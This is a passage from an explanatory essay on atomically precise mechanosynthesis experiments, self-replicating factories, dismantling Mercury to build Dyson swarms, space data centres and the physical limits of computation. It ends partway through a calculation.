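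Meanwhile, at the request of the United States Congress, the National Research Council, which advised the government on science, gave its opinion in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The report accepted that people could calculate how such manufacturing might perform, but found that several important results could not be "reliably predicted": the range of reactions that machines could eventually carry out, and their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

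### A microscope turned upside down

CBN Nano Technologies is a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company, and Freitas and Merkle helped write its main papers. Its method adapts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which IBM's physicists used to position single atoms in 1990. An ordinary one moves a sharp metal needle just above a surface. When a voltage is applied, electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres between needle and surface. The microscope raises and lowers the needle to keep the current constant, which traces the bumps that single atoms make.

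The needle is a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly which atoms are at its tip, and those atoms can change during the work. A researcher who wants to make a strong bond has to know both reactants. The uncertainty mattered less for IBM's xenon atoms, which were only resting on their surface.

CBN's researchers swapped the two sides. In their "inverted-mode" microscope, the moving part is a silicon pyramid with a flat top, and tall molecules standing on the opposite surface replace the needle. As the flat top passes over a molecule, the current through that molecule produces an image of the flat top. The building also takes place on the flat top, so the workpiece moves while the molecules serve as fixed tools. After one molecule reacts with the silicon, the operators can inspect the result with an unused molecule nearby.

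The company began by making suitable molecules. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a co-author's blog post about a preprint of the same name, describes a germanium atom with four short arms, each a carbon atom capped with iodine. Three arms bond to a silicon surface. Removing the iodine from the free fourth arm exposes a reactive carbon atom. The researchers wanted a rigid core, arms that match the spacing of the silicon atoms, and a shape that can land in only a few positions, so that they would know how each molecule was oriented. They imaged the molecules at 77 K (−196°C) but did not yet build anything with them.

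### Moving hydrogen, carbon and silicon

In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues used a taller tool to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon. Its body is a small cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. Three legs hold it to the surface, and its head is a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The researchers heated the silicon pyramid to about 1,200°C, which left a clean, flat area tens of nanometres across.

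The operators removed the cap with a voltage, lined the head up with one chosen hydrogen atom, and set the voltage to zero. They then brought the two sides 0.2 nanometres closer and pulled them apart. If nothing had happened, they tried again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time. In the paper's example, the hydrogen moved to the tool at a depth of 0.35 nanometres.

They calculated that the energy is about 2 electronvolts lower with the hydrogen on the carbon than on the silicon, but when the gap is wide, the hydrogen must first cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. The barrier falls to zero as the gap narrows. Heat supplies only about 0.03 electronvolts even at room temperature, and the experiment ran at 4.4 K (about −269°C), so heat alone would practically never have moved the hydrogen across the wide gap. No current was flowing either, so the mechanical movement is by far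 the best explanation.

Removing an atom is easier than adding one, because the tool doesn't have to release anything. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had also added carbon. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, mostly with voltage pulses, to make two reactive sites, then pressed an uncapped tool between the sites. The outer atom of the tool's carbon pair bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the tool away, the pair broke off and settled across the two sites.

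Smalley thought this release would often fail. The company calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 for the silicon–carbon bond, so the carbon pair should, if anything, have stayed on the tool. In practice it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The National Research Council had warned about this kind of gap between calculation and result, though here the result was better than the calculations had suggested.

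By repeating the process, Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also pressed a tool against a pair already on the surface, which added two more atoms and made a chain of four, their longest. Their most complicated sequence ended with two such chains side by side. At 4 K, the structures stayed unchanged for days, and the pairs for up to weeks.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper from June (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes using the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. The tool was much less predictable there. It left its carbon on the silicon in only 54 per cent of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon every time and never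 left carbon behind.

| Operation | Successes | Rate | Temperature | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | 4.4 K | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
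| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 4 K | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | 4 K | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 63 of 63 | 100% | 4 K | Blue and colleagues |
| The same, at a higher temperature | 100 of 100 | 100% | 77 K | Blue and colleagues |

The perfect scores measure only whether the tool took silicon or left carbon. Occasionally the tool also dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed loose on the surface. In one case the operators noticed the loose atom and removed it with another tool. They then cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence.

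The researchers also ran into the problem with surfaces that worried Jones. When they removed silicon atoms from certain neighbouring positions, the remaining atoms spontaneously paired up in a new arrangement, even at 4 K, where there is hardly any heat to set atoms moving. Anyone who builds with such surfaces will have to predict these shifts and design around them.

### How far to trust the results

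The researchers can't see directly which atoms they have placed. They infer it from how the image changes, how well it matches a computer simulation, and how the tool behaves afterwards. The evidence is good for the carbon pairs but a little weaker for the four-atom chain, because the simulation shows a dark line that the real image lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute the difference to limited resolution. The company has also made the same carbon pairs by firing electrons at acetylene and ethylene on silicon, as MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) report in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*. That result helps confirm what the images show, although it comes from the same company.

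These papers are preprints, and Future Timeline (2026) noted in June that the carbon paper had not yet been peer reviewed. Blue and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot to imitate a reviewer before they finished their text, but an AI system's comments can't replace those of a rival laboratory. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments.

The company also has a stake in the outcome, since it wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents. It keeps the data behind the June paper private as intellectual property, though academics may ask for more. The Canadian government paid part of the cost. None of this makes the results wrong, and the papers do report their failures. The separate steps also fit earlier work elsewhere. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues in Japan used a related microscope to swap atoms between its tip and a surface at room temperature.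 Still, the success rates come from a single laboratory, so they are provisional.

If the results hold up, they refute Smalley's general claim. The operators moved one object straight towards another and made a chosen bond at a chosen place, without needing a finger for each atom, and the tool let go. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a cryonics newsletter essay written in the hope that such machines will repair frozen bodies, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have proved to be design problems, not fundamental barriers. That is fair for the few reactions tried so far, but Smalley could still be right about many others, since the 54 per cent result shows how easily a tool can do two different things.

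Jones's objections are harder to judge from these experiments, which contain no gears, bearings or motors. The experiments were also done in the cold, which makes positioning easier. By the formula for σ, a tool at 4.4 K shakes about an eighth as far as it would at room temperature. At 77 K it shakes half as far, so the silicon results are closer to ordinary conditions than the temperature alone would lead one to expect. But warmth also gives more of the unwanted reactions enough energy to happen.

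### How reliable is reliable enough?

A success rate of 93 per cent is high for a single reaction, but errors accumulate over many steps. The four steps that produce two four-atom chains had success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so an uninterrupted run would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent per step, a run of a thousand steps would practically never succeed.

A diamond cube less than 200 nanometres across contains a billion atoms. To have an even chance of building it flawlessly, one atom at a time, a machine could make no more than about one error in 1.4 billion operations. The redesigned tool's 163 successes are far too few to establish such a low error rate. A tool that failed nearly 2 per cent of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 163 times in a row. Demonstrating an error rate below one in a billion would require about three billion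 trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial a second.

Machines don't have to be this accurate if they can find and repair their mistakes. The enzymes that copy DNA insert a wrong letter about once in every 100,000, but proofreading and repair reduce the final error rate to around one in a billion. CBN's operators can also inspect a site and correct it, as they did with the loose silicon atom. At present they have to make a new image after every attempt, which is far too slow for a billion atoms. Many products would also work with some atoms out of place, as a steel beam does, though a molecular gear might not.

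The range of products is also narrow so far. Machine parts would need carbon frameworks that branch, form rings and extend in three dimensions, rather than four-atom chains. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the company will next try carbon pairs that carry hydrogen. These are lopsided, so the operators will have to control which way each one points as well as where it goes.

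### From 18 atoms to a kilogram

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, which would keep one tip busy for about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ years at an atom a second. To finish in an hour, the tips together would have to place 1.4 × 10²² atoms every second. The number of tips required depends on how fast each one works:

| Atoms per second from each tip | Tips needed to build a kilogram in an hour |
|---|---|
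| 1 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row uses Drexler's speed and gives 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tips, or 14 thousand trillion. If each were an arm with four million atoms, as in *Nanosystems*, together they would weigh about a gram, not counting the machinery that feeds and drives them.

The difficulty is making that many arms. A workshop that made one arm a second would need more than 400 million years to finish. Engineers can already make small arrays of tips with chip-industry methods, and in the 2000s IBM built a data-storage prototype with 4,096 tips. Even if each tip could place a million atoms a second, the array would take almost 400 million years to assemble a kilogram of material. Chip factories make billions of transistors at once by printing patterns, but printing does not put each atom where a design requires it.

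Drexler's proposal therefore depends on machines that make machines. Starting from one arm, 54 doublings would produce enough. *Nanosystems* estimates that a production system could double its capacity in less than 10⁴ seconds, and at that pace the 54 doublings would take about six days. Smalley had calculated in 2001 that a lone assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of product. He also concluded that the idea only made sense with assemblers that copied themselves.

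CBN's tools are a long way from this. Chemists can make the tool molecules in a flask, where a single gram contains more than 10²¹ of them, but they can't make the equipment that moves each molecule to the right place that way. At present, that equipment is a microscope in a refrigerated vacuum chamber. Each molecule is also used up after delivering two carbon atoms, and it weighs about 19 times as much as they do. Building a kilogram of carbon this way would therefore consume about 19 kilograms of tools, unless somebody finds a way to reload them.

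No one has reported a mechanosynthetic machine that makes any part of itself, let alone a complete copy. In 2006 the National Research Council could not predict four things about such machines. The experiments give a first indication of two of them, the range of reactions and the error rates, but almost no information about how fast a factory could work or how much energy it would waste. Living cells show that self-copying molecular machinery is possible in water, but the case for a dry version still rests on Drexler's calculations.

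### Grey goo

Machines that copy themselves might also be hard to stop. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator that makes a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if their supplies lasted that long. "Grey goo" became the popular name for the danger that such machines would escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves.

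Drexler's replicators would run out of supplies. *E. coli* copies itself almost as quickly, yet bacteria have not overrun the Earth in more than three billion years, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. An artificial replicator might avoid some of those limits, but it would still give off heat. Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators would need about 20 months to consume all living things if they warmed the planet by no more than about 4°C. Faster replicators would be hotter and easier to detect.

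Drexler came to regard the scenario as a distraction. In 2004 he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In a paper that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory doesn't need free-roaming replicators. Its machines could be fixed in place and depend on prepared chemicals and outside instructions, so they could no more escape and multiply than the tools in a car plant. A replicator that gathered its own materials and energy would be much harder to design, and nobody would make one by accident. They were more concerned that people would deliberately use molecular manufacturing to make weapons.

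## Could a planet be taken apart?

Large, crude diggers and launchers could in principle take a planet apart, but they would need enormous power. In 1960, Dyson published an early estimate of the energy needed to dismantle Jupiter.

### Dyson's two papers

Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, asked what ultimately limits the growth of a technically advanced species, and answered that it is the supply of matter and energy. In the solar system, he took the limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun. He offered three calculations to show that using so much was "not absurd":

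1. Industry that grows by 1 per cent a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years.
2. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging its material would use about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun gives off in 800 years. This is roughly four times the bare minimum needed to pull the planet apart.
3. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick. People could live in this layer, alongside the machinery for using the sunlight that fell on it.

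Energy use grew about twice as fast as Dyson assumed, averaging 2.1 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith.

Dyson was describing what other civilizations might have done, and he wrote that he was not arguing that people would do the same. But he expected "Malthusian pressures", meaning growth that presses against the available resources, to drive any intelligent species to do it within a few thousand years of industrialising. That part of his argument now looks weaker, because the United Nations expects the human population to peak in the 2080s. Energy use could still keep growing, but only if each person kept wanting more energy for centuries.

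In 1966 Dyson returned to the subject in an essay for a volume honouring the physicist Hans Bethe. According to Wright (2020), a review by the astronomer Jason Wright, Dyson argued that no law of physics prevents people from building light, rigid structures up to a million kilometres across, or from using planets as the raw material. Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever Happened to Dyson Spheres* describes the method. Engineers would lay metal grids over a planet, and solar-powered satellites would apply magnetic fields to them, turning the planet into the moving part of an electric motor. Over tens of thousands of years it would spin faster until material at its equator flew off. Jupiter now turns once in just under ten hours. If it kept its present shape, material at its equator would come loose when a turn took about three hours.

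In a 1998 interview that Web of Stories published as *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson said he "wasn't advocating that". He was pointing out that aliens might have done it.

### Why he meant a swarm

Dyson's first paper described "an artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star", and many readers pictured a solid shell. Later that year he replied that a solid shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on separate orbits. In the 1998 interview he blamed science-fiction writers for the rigid version.

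An object in orbit needs no support, because its sideways motion keeps it from falling into the star. A shell can't orbit this way, because even if it spun, its poles would stay still and the star's gravity would pull them inward. The shell would have to support itself like a dome, and Wright calculates that a shell ten metres thick would need a material about a billion times stiffer than the stiffest one known. Making the shell much thicker doesn't help, because its own gravity then begins to crush it.

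A shell would also drift. A uniform shell's gravity cancels out everywhere inside it, so the shell and the star exert no net force on each other. After a small push, the shell would keep moving until it hit the star. Centauri Dreams' *Stability of Interstellar Big Dumb Objects* (2026) notes that a solid sphere would need constant adjustment to stay in position.

### The energy needed to lift a planet

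Imagine removing a planet one thin layer at a time and carrying each layer so far away that it never falls back. When the ball that remains has mass m and radius r, lifting a layer of mass dm takes an energy of

G m dm / r

G is the gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. If the whole planet has mass M, radius R and the same density throughout, then m = Mr³/R³. Adding up the layers gives

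E = ∫₀ᴿ (3GM²r⁴ / R⁶) dr = 3GM² / 5R

Physicists call this the planet's gravitational binding energy. The table compares it with the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and with humanity's present power use, 1.9 × 10¹³ watts.

| Planet | Binding energy | Time at the Sun's full output | Time at humanity's present power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 80 minutes | 3 billion years |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² J | 7 days | 370 billion years |

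Real planets are denser towards the centre, which makes the Earth's binding energy about a tenth higher than it would be if its density were uniform. No method of taking a planet apart can use less energy than its binding energy. For Mercury, that means an average of at least 5.4 million joules per kilogram, which is only slightly more than a kilogram of TNT releases, but the planet has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms.

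The Sun therefore gives off enough energy in 80 minutes to dismantle Mercury. The difficulty is capturing that energy and using it to dig up the planet's material and launch it.

### Mercury in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, proposed capturing the energy with solar collectors made from Mercury, which is small, rich in metal and close to the Sun. Their plan, which draws on unpublished work by Bradbury, uses power from the collectors to dig up more of the planet.

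1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. The panels power mining equipment and electromagnetic launchers, which throw material into space. A tenth of the energy goes into the launch. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing the material, or becomes waste.
3. Factories turn half the material into collectors, mostly large, light mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Processing the material and placing the collectors in orbit takes five years.
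4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury. A third of the sunlight that reaches them arrives as useful energy.
5. The extra power digs up a larger batch, and the cycle repeats.

The growth is very fast. At Mercury's distance, sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels yield 3 × 10⁹ watts, as much as three large power stations. A tenth of that power can launch 33 kilograms of material a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors at the thickness in the plan. A complete sphere at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Starting from one square kilometre, 670-fold growth every five years would exceed that area within 30 years.

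In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. They argue that the details hardly matter as long as each cycle provides the energy for the next. The arithmetic partly supports this. If each square kilometre of collectors produced only 6.7 more in five years, a hundredth as many, the job would take 19 cycles, or about 95 years. But if each cycle failed to replace the equipment it wore out, the job would never finish.

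They also wrote that a major government could plausibly set up a small mine on Mercury with 2013 technology, though it would be expensive and was unlikely to happen. No spacecraft has yet made a soft landing there.

### On to other galaxies

In the next step, which the title of their paper refers to, the finished swarm would power magnetic guns that launched probes towards other galaxies. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that could land on an asteroid and copy itself using the material there. Because the guns would accelerate the probes, most would need rocket fuel only to slow down. Dust could destroy some probes, so the plan is to send two to each galaxy, or 40 at the highest speed.

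| How the probe slows down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with a 30-gram replicator | Launch time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

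The times assume that the launch uses all the swarm's power. On arrival, the replicators would build new swarms and launch probes to the other stars in their galaxy, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star. The farthest journeys would still take billions of years.

The "six hours" depends on a replicator that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight by comparison with living things, noting that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a giant acorn factory. But an acorn grows in soil and air that other organisms have helped to make. The 500-tonne figure comes from a probe that Freitas designed in 1980, using much more conservative technology. Using that figure would raise the six hours to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

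### Where would the heat go?

Heat is a more serious problem for the Mercury plan than energy. If a tenth of the energy lifts material, taking the whole planet apart uses about 1.8 × 10³¹ joules, and most of the other nine-tenths becomes heat. In space, a planet can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate of

P = σAT⁴

A is the surface area, T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. If all the waste heat were released on Mercury over four years, the planet's surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away. That is more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface, and any machine would vaporise at a much lower temperature.

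Delivering the power is also hard. No arrangement of mirrors can focus more power onto each square metre of Mercury than a square metre of the Sun's surface emits. This limits the total to about 5 × 10²¹ watts, but the last four years need an average of more than 10²³ watts. The plan avoids this limit by converting sunlight into another form, such as microwaves, before beaming it, but equipment on the ground would still have to absorb all that power.

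Builders could reduce the heat by processing the material in orbit and making the launchers very efficient. They could also leave most of Mercury where it is. Armstrong and Sandberg got their average of 3.9 kilograms per square metre of collector by dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area of a sphere around the Sun, but they expected the actual collectors to be iron film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Enough film to cover that sphere would have a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Wright calculates that sunlight would blow away any sheet lighter than 0.8 grams per square metre, so a complete swarm would need at least a ten-thousandth of Mercury's mass.

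The next table shows how long Mercury would need to shed the heat if its surface stayed at 700 K, about its present temperature at noon. The two cases with processing in orbit assume launchers that waste 10 per cent of their energy.

| Material removed | Where factories process it | Heat released on Mercury | Time needed to shed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole planet | On Mercury | 1.6 × 10³¹ J | 600,000 years |
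| The whole planet | In orbit | 2 × 10²⁹ J | 7,000 years |
| Enough for the film, if half is usable | In orbit | 7 × 10²⁶ J | 25 years |

These times are not strict minimums, because each load could carry some heat away by leaving hot. The frames and engines would lengthen the last one. But the comparison suggests that building a swarm able to collect most of the Sun's light would be far easier than dismantling a planet, and might conceivably be finished in decades. Removing all of Mercury in 31 years would require a way of cooling it that Armstrong and Sandberg don't describe. They mention the hot core as a worry, but suggest its heat might help power the work.

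### Materials, breakdowns and collisions

Mercury contains plenty of iron, but most of it is in the core. NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft, which orbited the planet until 2015, found only about 2 per cent iron in the surface. For this reason, Armstrong and Sandberg expected the first collectors to need less iron. Mirrors and heat engines are fairly easy to make, whereas solar cells require very pure materials, which are harder to make from mixed rock.

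They also model only power, assuming there will always be enough diggers and launchers to use it. In the last four years of the work, these machines would have to remove an average of about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms every second, roughly what people now extract from the Earth in 25 years. The machines would have to multiply along with the collectors.

The machines would also have to last, because their number grows only if a machine works for longer than it takes to build a copy of itself. Freitas's probe would need 500 years to copy itself, so its essential parts would have to survive at least that long, or the probe would have to repair them. Faster copying makes this easier, but sunlight at Mercury is more than six times as strong as at Earth and would wear equipment out sooner.

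The finished swarm would need constant control. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimated how long a swarm would survive if its collectors moved on random orbits. A collector can expect to be hit after roughly

t = (orbital period) / 2πF

where F is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, t is about two months. The whole swarm could break up in little more than two days, because among so many collectors some would collide almost at once, and each collision could throw out hundreds of fast fragments. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a filled swarm with random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

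A working swarm would use planned orbits rather than random ones. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that astronomers have already designed suitable orbits, and that collectors would have ample energy for small corrections. Lacki's result matters more if the guidance fails. The gravity of planets or companion stars could then make even carefully arranged orbits cross within some millions of years. A partial swarm would be safer. One that blocked 1 per cent of the light would typically go a hundred times as long before a collision as a full one.

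### Factories that build factories

All these plans depend on industry that can copy itself without people. Armstrong and Sandberg base their confidence on the assumptions that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does and that they can automate any task they can perform. Neither assumption establishes when such industry would be possible, or whether a factory could copy itself from the raw materials on Mercury.

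In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build a second factory in about a year. The group thought the factory might supply 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed, and that the rest, such as computer chips and precision bearings, could come from Earth.

Even if only 4 per cent of the factories' mass came from Earth, exponential growth would make that a problem. After 30 doublings the factories would weigh about 10¹¹ tonnes, and the Earth would have had to send more than four billion tonnes of parts. That is over twice the world's annual steel production, and 30 doublings would not be nearly enough to take Mercury apart. The plan therefore depends on the factories making even the last few parts, which are also the hardest.

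Existing machines are a long way from copying themselves. In 2008 the engineer Adrian Bowyer and his colleagues used their RepRap, a low-cost 3D printer, to print the plastic parts for another RepRap. People still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer. Fanuc, a Japanese company, uses robots to build robots and can leave them unattended for weeks, but other companies supply the chips and many of the materials. The only industrial system that makes all its own parts is the whole world economy, which relies on billions of people.

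In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimated that if AI did all the mental work and robots did the physical work, factories using roughly today's physical technology could double about once a year. They thought advanced nanotechnology might eventually shorten the doubling time to days or weeks. The yearly figure is for industry on Earth, where mines, roads and suppliers already exist, so it isn't an estimate of how long a factory on Mercury would take to copy itself from bare rock.

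Growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings. The total time depends almost entirely on how long each one takes:

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's 1980 probe | 500 years | 27,500 years |
| World economy, at 3% growth a year | 23 years | 1,300 years |
| NASA's lunar factory, or Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories | 1 year | 55 years |
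| Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, on average | 7 months | 31 years |

A superintelligence might shorten the doubling time by designing better factories, but it would still have to build the early ones and find out what broke. The figures in the table also hold only if growth never slows, and the heat on Mercury, for example, might slow it.

### Changing a planet without dismantling it

Terraforming, which means altering a planet's air and surface until people can live there, is a much smaller change than dismantling the planet. It relies on the gravity that dismantling has to overcome. Giving Mars an atmosphere with the Earth's surface pressure would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of gas, six millionths of the planet's mass.

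Even terraforming Mars may be impossible with the materials available there. In 2018 the planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards estimated that releasing the planet's readily accessible carbon dioxide would raise its atmospheric pressure to only about 2 per cent of the Earth's and warm it by less than 10°C. In 2024 Samaneh Ansari, Edwin Kite and colleagues proposed warming Mars with tiny metal rods instead, which factories there would release into the air at about 30 litres a second. The rods would trap enough heat to raise the temperature by more than 30°C, but the air would still be too thin to breathe.

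The two projects also suit different aims. Terraforming Mars would give living things one more planetary surface and people somewhere to walk outdoors, which a swarm of mirrors would not provide. Dyson's layer, built from Jupiter, would have more than two billion times the area of the Earth's surface, so a superintelligence that wanted energy and computers would have little reason to terraform Mars.

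### Computers in orbit

Companies have begun to plan data centres in space, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research programme on satellites that carry its AI chips and communicate by laser. Google planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027, and it modelled an 81-satellite cluster about two kilometres across. Sam Altman had mentioned a Dyson sphere on a podcast that July, as a passing thought about where data centres might go.

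SpaceX has made the largest proposal. At the end of January 2026 it asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, and described them as a first step towards a Type II civilization. A few days later its head, Elon Musk, wrote that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity annually, at 100 kilowatts per tonne.

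A hundred gigawatts is almost twice the average of 55 gigawatts of electricity that Gurses estimates all the world's data centres used in 2025. The Sun gives off almost four thousand trillion times as much as 100 gigawatts, so the capacity from one year of such launches would have to double about 52 times to make a complete swarm.

Musk also wrote that factories on the Moon, using electromagnetic launchers, could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellite capacity a year and so tap a significant share of the Sun's power. At a steady 1,000 terawatts a year, reaching 1 per cent of the Sun's output would take nearly four billion years. To do it within a human lifetime, the factories would have to build more factories as well as satellites.

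## How much computing can matter do?

Even a civilization that captured all the Sun's light could do only a limited amount of computing with it. A computer's speed depends on its energy, and much of that energy becomes heat that the computer must shed. Its matter can hold only a finite number of bits, and its parts can't exchange messages faster than light.

### Energy limits speed

A computer works by changing from one state to another, as when a switch goes from off to on. In 1998 the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to reach a clearly different state. The constant ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The most operations a computer can perform per second is therefore

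2E / πħ

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied this to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more switches makes each one slower, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

Lloyd called this machine the "ultimate laptop", but nobody could build it. Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the formula counts only energy above the lowest state a system can reach, and nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its atoms. To use it, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine would also have to get rid of its errors. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, this would require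 4 × 10²⁶ watts to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun gives off. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) also shows that only a restricted class of quantum states can reach the maximum speed.

Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Sandberg (1999) points out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that at higher speeds each change involves more energy than a chemical bond can withstand, and the computer starts to break up. Kurzweil's figure for a one-kilogram "cold" computer is 10⁴² calculations per second (cps), a hundred times Lloyd's.

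### Erasing a bit gives off heat

In the 1950s von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer corrected him in 1961 by showing that only operations that lose information have this cost. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output knows the input. An AND gate gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it gives 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced the result, and the gate has lost the information about which one did. That information ends up in the random motion of the surroundings, as heat. For each erased bit, the heat is at least

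k_B T ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This is the Landauer limit. Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to it in 2012 by using a laser to push a tiny bead from either of two positions into a chosen one.

Erasing one bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature, takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation in Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter erased a bit, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 200 times the power the whole Earth absorbs from the Sun. A computer that fast would vaporise unless it erased almost no bits.

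### Memory and delay

A system that can be in W distinguishable states stores log₂ W bits. A thousand two-way switches have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so they store a thousand bits. The most general limit for an object of mass M kilograms and radius R metres is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ × M × R bits. Moravec's figure of about a megabyte in a hydrogen atom is based on this limit, and no known device comes close to it. For the ultimate laptop, Lloyd counted the available states in more detail and got 2 × 10³¹ bits. Drexler's design for molecular memory needs about ten atoms per bit, so a kilogram of carbon would store about 5 × 10²⁴ bits.

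Reading so much memory is a separate problem. A single channel running at 10¹² bits per second would take about 3,200 years to read 10²³ bits, so a dense computer needs an enormous number of channels working at once.

Signals also take time to cross a large computer, because they can't travel faster than light. Sandberg compares this delay with the time a mind needs for one step of thought. In a human brain the two are about equal. A nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross the brain, and a neuron takes about as long to fire. He estimates that a mind working at human speed could spread over 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it. A mind that thinks a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres to stay as well connected.

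If such a mind spread itself over a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, a message between two of its parts would take 11 minutes on average, which the mind would experience as 21 years. Sandberg suggests that a large mind could have layers, with small, fast parts doing most of the processing and slower ones coordinating them. Human brains work somewhat like this, since people pull their hands away from a hot stove before they consciously feel pain. But with delays of 21 years, the swarm might be more like a civilization than one person.

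### Testing Kurzweil's figure for 2099

Kurzweil's figure for human and machine civilization in 2099 is 10⁶⁰ cps. At 300 K, the Sun's whole output pays for

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ = 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second

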